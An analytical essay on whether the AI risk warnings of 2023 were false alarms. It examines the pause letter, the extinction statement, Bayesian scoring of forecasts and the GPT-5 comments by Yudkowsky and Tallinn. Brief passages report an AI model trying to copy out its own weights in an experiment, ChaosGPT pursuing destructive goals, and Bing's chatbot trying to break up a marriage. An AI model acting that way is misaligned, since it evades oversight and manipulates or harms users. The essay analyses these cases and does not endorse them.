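# Did the AI warnings of 2023 cry wolf?

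## What the crying-wolf charge says and how a warning can be scored

The crying-wolf charge is that AI safety advocates warned of imminent danger, were wrong, and deserve less belief from now on. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, put it to a panel at the newspaper's DealBook Summit on 4 December 2024. He said the advocates had a "crying wolf problem" and that people were starting to discount their predictions because AI systems "keep being released and keep not ending the world".

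AI safety advocates argue publicly that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and needs restraint. Their opponents often call them "doomers". *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, which introduces a set of interviews with them, describes a small but influential community of researchers, scientists and policy experts. Some of them took part in a session with Roose, published as The New York Times' *The A.I. Revolution* (2024), which mixed people from AI safety, investment and policy. The ten listed participants included Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and Sarah Guo, founder of the venture capital firm Conviction.

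Most of the warnings at issue date from 2023. OpenAI had launched the chatbot ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and in March 2023 it released GPT-4, a much stronger model. Later that month, researchers and executives signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training any model more powerful than GPT-4. In May Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks had helped make such systems possible, quit Google and began to speak about the dangers of AI. According to Fortune (2026), the public mood at the time was mostly astonishment, and Hinton had to persuade people on the merits of his warning, without help from a backlash against AI.

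Roose himself contributed to the alarm early in 2023, when he published a conversation in which Microsoft's new Bing chatbot tried to break up his marriage. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, a report hostile to the AI alarm in general, treats that story as a turning point in press coverage, which until then had mostly concerned copyright and cheating students. A Longview Investigations podcast about the same months presents a chatbot professing love alongside a technology executive pleading for regulation.

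Much of the fear was about the next generation of models, usually called "GPT-5", which would be more capable than GPT-4. Some of it was about a more distant prospect, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do nearly any intellectual task a human can. By 2025, models well beyond GPT-4 were in daily use and had caused no catastrophe.

### Two accusations under one name

The charge of crying wolf can mean either of two things. The historical version is that every new technology has frightened somebody, the fears came to nothing, and AI is the latest example. The track-record version is that AI safety advocates made specific predictions about specific models, and those predictions failed.

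Guo made the historical version of the charge on Roose's panel, saying that people had at some point taken everything from trains to electricity for the end of the world. Her examples are poor, because trains and electricity raised fears of local damage. Victorian doctors speculated in medical journals about a "railway madness" brought on by speed and jolting, and New Yorkers turned against overhead wiring after a lineman, John Feeks, died on the wires in public view. But according to Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, an essay sceptical of predictions of doom, there was no popular fear in that era that technology would end civilisation. The closest thing was a worry that coal would run out, which hardly spread beyond intellectuals.

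The essay's material supports the historical version of the charge better than Guo's does. It dates the first popular techno-apocalypse to the years after the First World War, when writers across the West expected ever stronger weapons to destroy civilisation, and then lists nuclear war, pollution and exhausted resources, overpopulation, global warming and AI. Civilisation is still here, and the pattern is real. It suggests that a modern public will find an apocalypse to believe in whether or not one is coming.

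It is unclear how much this record tells us about AI. The Palladium essay concedes that each prediction has its own reasoning and needs its own evaluation. There are plenty of examples of groundless fears, but also of dangers that people feared too late, such as tobacco and leaded petrol. Neither list supports a general argument unless someone shows which mistake is more common, and nobody seems to have counted. Every past prediction of human extinction was also bound to have failed, because nobody would be left to record a correct one.

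Historical comparisons are more useful when they account for what the experts thought. In 2008 a man in Hawaii sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, arguing that it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. CERN, the laboratory that runs it, answered with a safety case that leading physicists endorsed. No comparable reassurance exists for advanced AI, and scientists of Hinton's standing are among those worried about it. They could still be wrong, but the collider case is a poor precedent for ignoring them.

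The track-record version has more bite. It concerns these people and these models, and anyone with patience can check it.

### A search for failed predictions

In December 2024, a writer who shares the advocates' fears examined the accusation, having often heard it but never seen an example of a false alarm. The writer began with five published instances of the accusation, including a Forbes opinion piece and a remark by Roose on his podcast, *Hard Fork*. None cited a specific prediction that had since failed. Some of the accusers offered calls for regulation as evidence, assuming that anyone who wants a rule at a given level of capability must be predicting disaster without it.

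The writer then asked on Twitter for concrete predictions of AI catastrophe that events had refuted. By the writer's own account, no reply met the standard, but several were uncomfortable.

The most solid example concerned a 2023 report from The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance. The report set a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies, at 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP). It said that models between that threshold and 10^26 FLOP could pose an existential risk if they were seriously misaligned. It called for their developers to submit to outside audits, tighten their security, and stop work on, or even withdraw, any model they could not show to be trustworthy. But the research group Epoch AI estimated that Meta had already passed the threshold with Llama 2-70B, which it released that summer as an open-weight model. Anyone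 can download the trained parameters of such a model, so its maker cannot recall it or enforce safeguards. The writer judged the threshold a mistake that feeds the impression of crying wolf, but denied that it was a prediction.

Another reply alleged that StopAI, a civil-resistance group, had once claimed that every model above 10^23 FLOP risked sudden human extinction, demanded that all such models be deleted, and later removed the claim from its website. The writer could not confirm this but found it believable, and counted it as the most straightforward case of crying wolf in the collection. Others named Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing theorist of AI risk, who holds that an AI could at any point improve itself into something far beyond human control but declines to say when. Others cited GPT-2, an early OpenAI model whose release the company delayed. OpenAI's stated worries then were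 misinformation and similar misuse, which are less severe than human extinction.

The method has obvious weaknesses. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the call, and the writer's followers leaned towards the safety side, so the people with the best evidence against the warnings may never have seen it. Volunteers also report only what they remember, and they are less likely to remember pages that have been deleted.

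The definition, "specific and since refuted", is also a high bar, as the writer admitted, and it misses a good deal of real exaggeration. At about the same time, a popular anonymous account reported that an AI model had tried to steal its own weights, the parameters that determine its behavior, and offered this as a sign that everyone might soon be dead. The model had done so in a situation that researchers set up as an experiment. One of them complained that the post gave a false impression. Another reader thought it a fair summary, and a third replied that a person can mislead by omission without saying anything literally false. The search would not have counted this episode, because no forecast failed in it.

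All this is weak evidence that failed predictions are rare. It is better evidence that the accusers had not troubled to produce any.

### Lies, false alarms and calls for caution

In Aesop's fable, the shepherd boy lies about a wolf several times to trick the villagers, and when a real one comes they stay at home. The idiom has since shifted, and neither of the two dictionary senses given in Surf Wiki's *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* requires a lie. Brewer's defines it as "to give a false alarm", and the Oxford English Dictionary as making false claims, with the result that people disbelieve later true ones. The accusation still stings partly because the boy in the fable lied.

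A false alarm is a sincere warning that was not followed by harm. An insincere warning calls for a different response, because a listener can count a sincere person's errors and adjust for them, but a liar's warnings carry no information about whether the danger is real.

Some critics do allege insincerity, mostly by companies. In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, Newport responded to the AI company Anthropic's claims about its model Claude Mythos by proposing to discount almost entirely what AI companies say until someone independent has verified it. That rule is sensible for people who sell the product, but it applies poorly to a scientist who has left his employer in order to speak. Even for the companies, it is a reason to check their claims, and checking may confirm them.

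*Should we cry "wolf"?* records a debate over another temptation, one short of lying, which is to sound the alarm about a harmless system to prepare people for a harmful one. One participant compared this to shouting "wolf" at a chihuahua. The villagers would be right to trust the shouter less, because he was using the word to signal which side he was on and what he wanted done, rather than to describe the animal. The participant preferred the honest version, in which the boy points to how badly the small dog's owners trained it and asks the village to prepare for a real wolf.

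Honest warnings also differ in what they assert. "This model will cause mass deaths" is a forecast of harm, and a harmless release counts against it. "This model could help a novice make a biological weapon" is a claim about capability. Testers examine it by measuring uplift, which is how much an AI system improves a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with other available help. The claim can be true even if nobody ever misuses the model, so a year without harm does not refute it, though a well-run test might. "No company should train a model of this size without an outside audit" is a call for precaution, which may look foolish or wasteful in hindsight but cannot be made false by events.

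Many of the accusers confused calls for precaution with forecasts, and read a demand for an audit as a prediction. Advocates sometimes make the opposite mistake and treat a call for precaution as if it implied no forecast. Anyone who asks others to accept a heavy burden must think the danger likely enough to justify it, and it's fair to ask how likely they think it is.

People may ignore the probability stated in a warning. In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, Spartz (2022) imagined a boy who shouts his exact estimate. The villagers come, see no wolf and call him an alarmist. By the third day nobody comes, and the wolf eats them. Spartz concluded that a low-probability catastrophe should be preceded by many false alarms, so they are poor evidence that it will never happen.

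A reader of the parable asked what the boy was claiming. He might mean that on any evening there is a 5% chance that a wolf will turn up, in which case villagers who panic have misunderstood him. Or he might shout that a wolf is in the village whenever he thinks the chance has reached 5%, in which case villagers will understandably learn to ignore him, as city dwellers ignore car alarms.

### How many false alarms are worth it

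A common defence of frequent warnings is that a false alarm costs much less than a missed attack. Suppose that a wolf attack costs the village 100 and that turning out to look costs 1. If 99 of 100 alarms are false, the villagers spend 100 on responding and save 100 by stopping the one real attack, so they break even. With fewer than 99 false alarms for each real attack, they come out ahead. When the loss is 100 times the cost of responding, it therefore pays to turn out whenever the chance of a wolf is above 1%.

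People who reason this way think the common fear of raising even one false alarm is a harmful mistake, because it keeps people silent until the danger is undeniable. A warning about a bad event is worth giving while the event is still unlikely, so most good warnings should be about events that do not happen.

The calculation assumes that responding to an alarm prevents the harm and requires little sacrifice. Opponents of AI restraint dispute both assumptions. If the possible loss is large enough, as with human extinction, the same calculation can also be used to excuse any number of false alarms. Defenders of the argument recognize this problem and don't want to give alarmists a permanent excuse for being wrong, so they would rather collect people's predictions and score them.

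One objection is that the person who raises an alarm and the people who respond to it may have different stakes. A wolf attack might harm the shepherd 100 times as much as an alarm does, but his neighbours only 10 times as much. With 19 false alarms for each real attack, the shepherd still benefits, because he accepts 20 units of harm to avoid 100. His neighbours accept 20 to avoid 10. They should have stopped coming once there were more than nine false alarms for each wolf, and when they do stop, the shepherd faces the next wolf alone, even though the alarms were still worthwhile for him. The ratio that matters is therefore the one for the people who have to respond. An advocate who weighs human extinction against a delayed product is in the shepherd's position, while a legislator or company that sees mainly the delay is in the neighbours' position. Researchers have used weather warnings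 to study whether people tire of false alarms.

Staying silent doesn't solve the problem either. Readers of Spartz's parable shared a companion piece in which two boys each hear a rustle on three occasions and put the chance of a wolf at 10% each time. One boy never calls out, and the wolf eats him on the third occasion. The other calls out every time, so his neighbours stop coming and he is eaten too. Another reader suggested borrowing from counter-terrorism, where officials watch threats continuously and agree in advance what each alert level will require them to do. Under that scheme, people would respond to a 5% warning in proportion to the risk, rather than ignoring it or panicking.

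### How much credit a warner should lose

Scoring can be exact if the warnings are. Suppose that one forecaster gives the next model a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and another gives it 0.1%, and that a listener trusts them equally, at 50% each. The model comes out and does no harm. The alarmed forecaster had given that outcome 90% and the calm one 99.9%. By Bayes' rule, the listener's trust in the alarmed forecaster is now

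0.9 / (0.9 + 0.999) ≈ 47%.

The harmless model has barely reduced the listener's trust in the alarmed forecaster, who said 10%. If both forecasters repeat their forecasts for four more models and those prove harmless too, the listener raises 0.9 and 0.999 to the fifth power to update that trust, which falls to about 37%. Trust would fall to 10% only after about 21 harmless models in a row. Had the alarmed forecaster said 90% at the start, a single harmless model would have cut trust to about 9%. If the first model had caused a catastrophe, trust in the forecaster who said 10% would have risen to about 99%.

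Roose's remark contains a sound intuition. Each system that fails to end the world should lower confidence in those who thought it might. How much it should do so depends almost entirely on the probability they gave, which people who make the crying-wolf charge usually leave out.

The same figures show why people can agree on the evidence and still disagree about what to do. If the listener weights the two forecasts by trust, their estimated chance of catastrophe starts at about 5% per model and falls to about 3.8% after five harmless ones. For someone who would lose 100 times as much in a catastrophe as they would give up by taking precautions, that is still well above the 1% at which precaution becomes worthwhile. For someone whose ratio is 10 to 1, the threshold is 10%, so precaution was not worthwhile even before the first model appeared.

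The example makes two simplifying assumptions. It assumes that every model has the same independent odds of causing harm, but an advocate may have expected trouble only from systems far more capable than the current ones. If so, a harmless chatbot doesn't test his claim. The example also assumes that nobody acted on the warning. If people did act, both forecasters would expect a quiet outcome, so it would not be evidence for one over the other. This is the prevention paradox, also called the preparedness paradox, in which a warning that people heed looks mistaken because the harm never comes.

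The larger problem is that most warnings include no number, and many include no date. A dated warning names a year or period by which a capability or harm could appear, so its author can be shown to be wrong. Many warnings also carry a hedge, a stated limit such as a probability, a condition or a range of years. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reported that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, lacks the evidence its title promises. Their complaint is hard to reconcile with the crying-wolf charge, because events cannot have refuted an unfalsifiable claim, though the two criticisms may well apply to different advocates. The writer who searched Twitter accepted a deadline, agreeing that it will be fair to say the safety community cried wolf if AI capable of disempowering humanity has not appeared within ten years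 at most.

Sceptics should be just as precise. The Argument reviewed predictions about AI for 2025 and found that those made "from vibes" had done badly, and that predictions based on dislike of AI were no better than those based on enthusiasm for it.

Scoring a warning therefore requires knowing exactly what its author claimed, by when it was supposed to happen, how likely the author said it was, on what condition, and what actually happened. The author may have claimed that harm would come, that a model would be capable of causing it, or that someone should take care. The answers are not always clear.

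## The two open letters of 2023

By that standard, nobody can score the two best-known collective warnings of 2023, because neither contains a date or a probability for any harm, or a claim that a particular model would be dangerous. In a March letter, the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in training. In May, the Center for AI Safety published a single sentence about extinction. Some critics have still read a prediction into these texts, which is partly understandable.

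### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated 22 March and had 27,565 signatures by 5 May. The institute is a non-profit, founded in 2014, that works to reduce extreme risks from powerful technologies. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, immediately and for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and it wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies could not arrange a pause quickly. Companies and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols that would make any system following them safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The institute also asked for measures that would take longer, including dedicated regulators, liability for harm and public money for safety research.

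The letter doesn't define "more powerful". Nine days after it appeared, the Future of Life Institute suggested in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) using training computation as a proxy and halting runs above some threshold. It added that the pause would not affect systems already on the market. GPT-4 would therefore have stayed on sale, which suggests that the signatories did not see it as the danger they were warning about.

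Most of the letter's unhedged claims are about the state of the industry. It said that laboratories were in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that nobody, including their makers, could understand, predict or reliably control. It also said that current systems were "becoming human-competitive at general tasks" and that nobody was planning for advanced AI with the care it needed. The letter was more tentative about harm, saying that human-competitive systems "can" pose profound risks and that advanced AI "could" bring a profound change in the history of life on Earth.

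The most frightening passage in "Pause Giant AI Experiments" consists of four questions about whether we should let machines flood our information channels with propaganda, automate away all the jobs, develop nonhuman minds that might eventually replace us, and risk losing control of our civilisation. The expected answer to each is plainly no. Readers come away picturing these outcomes, although the questions don't assert that any of them will happen. The letter does not use the word "extinction".

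The institute's letter contains one real forecast. Among other things, the institute wanted well-funded institutions to cope with "the dramatic economic and political disruptions (especially to democracy) that AI will cause". The word "will" leaves no hedge, but the forecast has no date, and "dramatic" is loose enough that two people could look at the same year and disagree about whether it had come true.

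The closest thing to a deadline in the institute's letter is about when to take a precaution. The institute quoted OpenAI's statement that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and replied, "That point is now."

The FAQ contains a plainer hedge than anything in the letter. The institute said it was assuming that AGI was possible and would come sooner than many had expected, but added, "Perhaps we, and many others, are wrong about this." Few readers of the letter are likely to have seen this caveat.

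### The extinction statement

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* is a single sentence. It says that the world should make reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" a priority, as it should for other dangers to whole societies, and gives pandemics and nuclear war as examples. The signatories included Hinton, his fellow AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

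The sentence is a recommendation. The signatories assumed that the risk exists and is large enough to be worth reducing, but they didn't say how large it is, when it would arrive, or which system it would come from. They compared it with pandemics and nuclear war to indicate how much attention it deserves. According to a short preamble, the statement was meant to make such worries easier to voice and to show how many experts shared them.

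The publicity went further than the sentence. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", although the sentence had said only that both risks should be priorities. The body of the release is more careful and refers to "advanced, future AI systems". *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*, by the Australian broadcaster ABC, quotes Hendrycks, the Center's director, using the present tense: "AI poses serious risks of human extinction". Someone who saw only the headlines could reasonably have thought the danger was close.

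On the day the statement was released, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that a global priority should be urgent as well as important. If the signatories thought that existing systems "or their immediate successors" might wipe everyone out, they argued, the company heads among them should shut their data centres at once, and the researchers should stop trying to make the systems safe and demand their elimination. The three critics concluded that most signatories did not believe this, and thought runaway AI was some way off and would need a significant scientific advance that nobody could foresee.

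They inferred this without polling anyone. But they were attacking the statement, and reading it as a prediction of imminent doom would have made that easier, yet they found that reading implausible.

### Whether a demand to pause is a prediction

The pause letter is the harder case because its signatories wanted AI experiments to stop at a particular point. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) summed up the 2023 letter as a call to halt experiments "before runaway AI destroyed humanity". It added that three years later AI had expanded in use and capability, "yet humans are still around". On this reading, the letter's demand implied a forecast that failed.

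There is a decent argument for reading the letter as a warning about the next generation of models. People do not normally ask an industry to stop work immediately unless they expect harm if it continues. The institute asked for a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4, so it presumably expected the harm to come from the next model up. The timing also supports this reading. Six months of safety research would be worth more later, when researchers have stronger systems to study, so anyone who expected trouble only from distant models had a reason to delay the pause until then.

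The institute's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, gave a different account of the letter. In *The Pause Letter*, Aguirre (2024) wrote that the word "experiments" was meant literally, because developers "do not know what capabilities, or risks, the next generation of AI will have". This is a claim about uncertainty rather than a prediction of harm. Aguirre also argued that the time to pause is before the danger is immediate. The FAQ acknowledges that building the institutions the letter called for would take longer than six months. If that takes years, it makes sense to start well before they are needed.

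The letter's wording supports Aguirre. Its reasons are ignorance and haste, which would have applied even if everyone had privately expected the next model to be harmless. But the letter still contains an implicit forecast, because such a heavy demand implies some chance of serious harm.

People differ on how large a chance of disaster justifies a pause. James Koppel, a software researcher who signed, argued that if powerful AI had even a 1% chance of eradicating humankind, nobody should pursue it. A demand for a pause can rest on a probability so low that one harmless release is almost no evidence against it. If the alarmed forecaster in the earlier calculation had given the next model a 1% chance of causing disaster instead of 10%, a harmless release would have cut the listener's trust only from 50% to about 49.8%.

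That makes the demand hard to refute by waiting to see what happens, but critics can raise serious objections that don't depend on how GPT-5 turned out. They can argue that companies could have established a model's safety without stopping, that a pause would have done more harm than the risk justified, or that it could never have worked. The Internet Governance Project makes the last argument. It says that every government and firm would have to comply, that rival states would have strong reasons to cheat, and that nobody could force a large country to obey. It also says that an effective pause would require surveillance of computing all over the world.

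The same article contains a weaker point, that most "AI doomers" have retreated from warning of extinction to claiming that AI will eliminate all human jobs. Some may have, but the pause letter already included a question about automating away all the jobs, so the worry about jobs was there from the start, at least in that letter.

### What the signatories believed

Staff at the institute wrote the letter in consultation with Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI organisations. The other signatories did not help draft it and first heard of it when the institute asked them to sign. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who sympathised with many of the letter's goals but declined to sign, wrote that many signatories "probably agree with each other about little else". He also noted in *If AI scaling is to be shut down* that Yudkowsky thought the letter did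 not go nearly far enough.

The best evidence on what the signatories thought is *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), a study by two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They emailed 143 early signatories within weeks of the letter, heard from 37 and interviewed 21 of them. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not expect the apocalypse that, in one respondent's words, "some parts of the document warn about". Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line". Another signatory thought that both the request and the reasons for it were wrong, and one had not read the whole letter.

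They signed mostly to draw the attention of the public and regulators to worries that differed a great deal. Vardi feared better phishing emails and a more divided society. He said "Doomsday is not upon us," but declined to say whether it was coming. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, was angry about careless engineering and the treatment of content moderators in Kenya. Others feared propaganda, people's attachment to chatbots, mass unemployment, or the concentration of power in a few companies. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, did not even want OpenAI to stop what it was doing. Koppel went furthest, believing that no system more powerful than GPT-4 was safe to develop.

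This was a course paper without peer review, and about three-quarters of the people contacted did not contribute. The early signatories whom the institute had approached personally also may not resemble the thousands who signed later. The paper therefore can't establish what share of all signatories feared extinction, but it does show that a signature was poor evidence of that fear.

The spread was just as wide six months later, when eight prominent signatories commented for the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023). The psychologist Gary Marcus complained that no company would disclose its training data and that nobody could keep language models "from making stuff up". The historian Yuval Noah Harari compared AI to an approaching alien fleet and said that without action "within a few years we might lose control of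 our planet". This is close to a dated warning. "Might" is a hedge and "a few years" is vague, but each further uneventful year should count against it. Koppel's view of models above GPT-4 is the other clear candidate for scoring, although he asserted only that building them was unsafe, not that they would do harm.

The letter can therefore be judged wrong only on a claim that its signatories shared. All the signatories who answered the students agreed that companies were developing AI too fast, which is a judgement about acceptable risk, and many claimed nothing more. Their individual forecasts have to be judged separately, so that people like Vardi aren't blamed for a prediction they never made. Expert names did much to make the letter famous, but its supporters can't count every signature as agreement with the gravest fear in the text and then, when critics assess that fear, reply that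 hardly any signatories believed it.

The extinction statement leaves less room for this. Everyone who signed it endorsed the view that AI might cause extinction and that the risk deserved priority, whatever they thought about the timing.

### Complaints of hype and fear in 2023

Critics attacked the pause letter within days, usually for exaggerating. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who wrote the newsletter AI Snake Oil, called it "criti-hype", or criticism that inflates the power of the thing it criticises. Their article *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* contrasted each speculative harm in the letter's questions with a present one. The institute 's letter raised the prospect of a flood of machine-made propaganda, but Kapoor and Narayanan pointed out that the hard part of disinformation is distributing it. They worried more about people trusting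 a chatbot's mistakes. The news site CNET, for example, had used an automated tool to draft 77 financial articles and later found errors in 41 of them. They also objected that the institute had taken OpenAI's word for GPT-4's abilities, since exams designed for humans are a poor measure of a model's usefulness at work.

Some of the people whose research the institute had cited were annoyed too. The first reference in the letter's footnotes is "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. Four of its authors replied with a statement, which Fox Business quoted in *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. They agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarking, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, said in that institute's *Elon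 Musk and Several Other Technologists Call for a Pause* that a focus on "hypothetical and long-term risks" distracted from the regulation people needed immediately.

AI enthusiasts disliked the letter for other reasons. *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism*, a letter to readers of the site deeplearning.ai, called the pause "ill-advised" and lamented that "doomsayers" were better than optimists at framing the story. Reid Hoffman, co-founder of the AI company Inflection, came closest to the charge of crying wolf. He said in Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) that the people behind the letter were "virtue signaling" and had damaged their credibility with AI developers, whom they would need. But he said this in September 2023, long before anyone could know how the next models would behave, so he cannot have been faulting them for a failed prediction.

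Kapoor, Narayanan and Myers West thought the dangers in the letter were speculative or too far off to deserve so much attention. In 2026, the Internet Governance Project treated the same dangers as something that should have arrived by then. The earlier critics were closer to the text and had a strong incentive to point out any absurd deadline in it, but they complained that the risks were remote. That is fairly strong evidence that later accounts added the deadline. The earlier critics also accused the letter of hype, but that charge concerned what GPT-4 could do in March 2023, so neither a few years without disaster nor a stronger successor to GPT-4 settles it.

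### What happened instead of a pause

No laboratory paused in response to the letter, and the partial halts of 2026 had other causes. The Future of Life Institute's *Our Pause Letter, Six Months Later* conceded that "a pause never materialized" and that the race between companies had, if anything, intensified. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, told The Guardian (2023) that he had never expected the letter to stop companies from working towards models more powerful than GPT-4, and blamed a "race to the bottom". A year after the letter, Aguirre wrote that the companies had sped up and were investing vast sums in the infrastructure to train still larger systems. By July 2026, OpenAI had reached GPT-5.6.

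The industry had therefore done what the institute asked it not to do, and no catastrophe followed. This is the best evidence the critics have. It shows that the world did not need this pause to survive these models, although governments and companies did take lesser precautions, and people disagree about how much those mattered. It doesn't show that going ahead was a good bet, because a risk can be unwise to take even if it usually ends safely.

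The institute preferred to judge the letter by the attention it drew. Aguirre listed an American executive order, an international summit in Britain and the European Union's AI Act among the developments of the first year after the letter. That timing doesn't prove the letter caused any of them, and the EU law was already in draft when the letter appeared. Still, Axios agreed that the letter had helped to make deep fears about AI respectable, and most of the students' respondents had wanted it to draw attention. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the institute, said he had supported the letter to make experts' fears known and see how people responded.

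After the failure, Hendrycks told Analytics India Magazine that companies would not pause voluntarily, so perhaps someone should build a "pause button" for use if things began to look much more dangerous. By 2026 this weaker demand had largely replaced the original one. Anthropic argued in June that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" the most advanced development. In July, AI company employees signed a letter of their own. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Fortune that "they don't want a pause". He said they were worried about how the technology was advancing, and that the companies wanted to be able to stop later, with outside support, if they had to.

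## What was said about GPT-5 in 2023 and what GPT-5 turned out to be

The pause letter did not mention GPT-5, but Yudkowsky and Tallinn soon did. Yudkowsky, who refused to sign the letter, published an article on 29 March 2023. Tallinn, who had helped to launch the letter, estimated the odds of disaster in a podcast interview that April. Their statements are closer to being testable than the letters are, because OpenAI released a model called GPT-5 on 7 August 2025.

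### Yudkowsky on GPT-5 and on superhuman AI

People remember Yudkowsky's TIME article mostly for its demands. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, and governments willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He mentioned GPT-5 in only one paragraph, which is about consciousness.

He thought GPT-4 was probably just imitating talk of self-awareness from its training data, although nobody understood its workings well enough to be sure. He imagined a GPT-5 that was "the same size of giant capability step as from GPT-3 to GPT-4". If people built that, he wrote, "we'll no longer be able to justifiably say 'probably not self-aware'", and the answer would become "I don't know; nobody knows." This alarmed him because such a system might deserve rights, and because being so unsure "means you have no idea what you are doing and that is dangerous".

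The danger he saw in GPT-5 was therefore that its makers would not understand it. He did not predict that it would kill anyone.

His forecast of mass death concerns a different kind of system. He wrote that if anyone built an AI of superhuman intelligence in conditions at all like those of 2023, the most likely result was that "literally everyone on Earth will die". He called this the obvious outcome, not a remote chance. But the forecast depends on someone building such an AI, and Yudkowsky gave no date for that. He wrote that nobody could calculate in advance when AI would cross the important thresholds.

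Some of Yudkowsky's sentences blur the two claims. When he wrote "If we go ahead on this everyone will die", "this" could mean building superhuman AI or continuing the large training runs he wanted to stop. He also thought a laboratory might "cross critical lines without noticing", so he can't have been certain that the next model would be safe. A hurried reader could easily conclude that he expected GPT-5 to be fatal. In a note added two days later, he made the condition explicit again by restating the claim as one about "a sufficiently powerful AI".

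One passage in the TIME article hints at a timeframe. Yudkowsky described the grief of a parent who sees a daughter lose her first tooth and thinks "she's not going to get a chance to grow up". Children usually lose their first tooth at about six, so the parent feared something that would happen before roughly 2035. The passage is too loose to count as a dated warning, but it suggests that Yudkowsky was thinking of a decade or so, most of which is still to come.

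### Tallinn's odds

Tallinn made his money as a programmer and entrepreneur at Skype. He then invested in AI companies, including DeepMind and Anthropic, to gain some influence over how they handled the dangers of AI. Twenty-nine days after GPT-4 came out, he spoke to host Nathan Labenz on *Pausing the AI Revolution?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution.

Labenz asked how likely a serious catastrophe was within two, five or ten years. Tallinn answered in terms of computing power. He put the chance of a "life ending disaster" at 1 to 50% for every tenfold increase in the computation that companies used for training, and said such increases were taking 6 to 18 months each. To get a single figure he took the geometric mean of the two ends:

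√(0.01 × 0.5) ≈ 0.07, or 7%.

He added that companies could probably manage another five or six tenfold increases, by which point "we are more likely dead than not". That doesn't follow from a 7% risk per increase. The chance of surviving six increases would be 0.93^6, or about 65%, which leaves a 35% chance of disaster. The chance of disaster would pass one half after ten increases, or after six if the risk were about 11% each time. Since 11% is well inside his range, the error matters little for his argument, but it does suggest that nobody should rely heavily on the numbers.

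Tallinn argued that more computation is dangerous because developers select a model by its behaviour, and many different motives can produce the same behaviour. In the method he called "summon and tame", a company spends hundreds of millions of dollars to create a mind it can't control, then examines it and tries to make it behave, which works while the mind is weak.

Labenz explained why the next model might not be weak. As developers scale up a model, its average error falls smoothly, but particular abilities can appear suddenly. His example was a test in which the model has to say whether someone was right to take a good bet that lost through bad luck. Larger models had been doing worse on this test than smaller ones, until GPT-4 scored almost perfectly. Nobody could have foreseen that from the smooth fall in average error, and a similar jump might happen in an ability that matters more.

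Tallinn was most worried about AI systems becoming better than any human researcher at developing AI. He said "Good luck humanity" about that prospect, in which the most capable systems on the planet would appear without human help and perhaps without anyone consulting a human.

Tallinn's direct remarks about a GPT-5 type project were tamer. Labenz asked how many organisations would be able to attempt one in five years. Tallinn preferred to guess for two years and said "probably a dozen", a figure he admitted to pulling out of thin air. He was forecasting how widely the technology would spread. His example of a dangerous model was GPT-6 rather than GPT-5. Somebody had recently built ChaosGPT, a program that used an existing model to pursue destructive goals, without success. Tallinn said that if you ran the same thing on GPT-6, "you might not be safe at all anymore".

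Tallinn was much bolder about the industry as a whole. He said that if the world could not constrain and slow large training runs, "then we're just going to die", and called this a fairly confident prediction. Labenz brought up a reported Anthropic fundraising document that described plans for a billion-dollar model. Tallinn, an investor in the company and an observer on its board, would not confirm it, but said that if accurate it was strong evidence of a race "that is going to get us killed". He did not say in either remark when this would happen.

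There is little reason to doubt that Tallinn meant it, because he had led a $124 million funding round for Anthropic and stood to profit from the models he wanted to stop. Later that April he told Semafor that his plan to steer the industry by investing in it had failed (*The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*, 2023). He still thought Anthropic took safety more seriously than any other laboratory he had seen, but said it was "dealing with dangerous stuff" and "I'm not sure if anyone should be."

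He also allowed that he might be wrong. In the interview with Labenz, he compared AI progress to driving towards a cliff and said people were starting to make out its shape through the fog. He said the cliff could still be "a mirage and a false alarm", in which case progress would level out and researchers would need new paradigms, but he thought it was more likely real than not. Few warnings from that spring describe what being mistaken would look like, and this one is specific enough to check.

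### Whether GPT-4 was a near miss

Labenz introduced the episode by asking how big a bullet the world had dodged with GPT-4. During the interview he asked Tallinn whether everyone had just survived a 7% chance of extinction.

Tallinn admitted that, in hindsight, he wanted to say no. But he thought that before GPT-4 existed, given what he knew about GPT-3 and didn't know about the new training run, it would have been unreasonable to put the risk below 1%. Labenz said he couldn't really disagree. Six months before, he had used an early version that had gone through almost no safety work, and it had affected him strongly.

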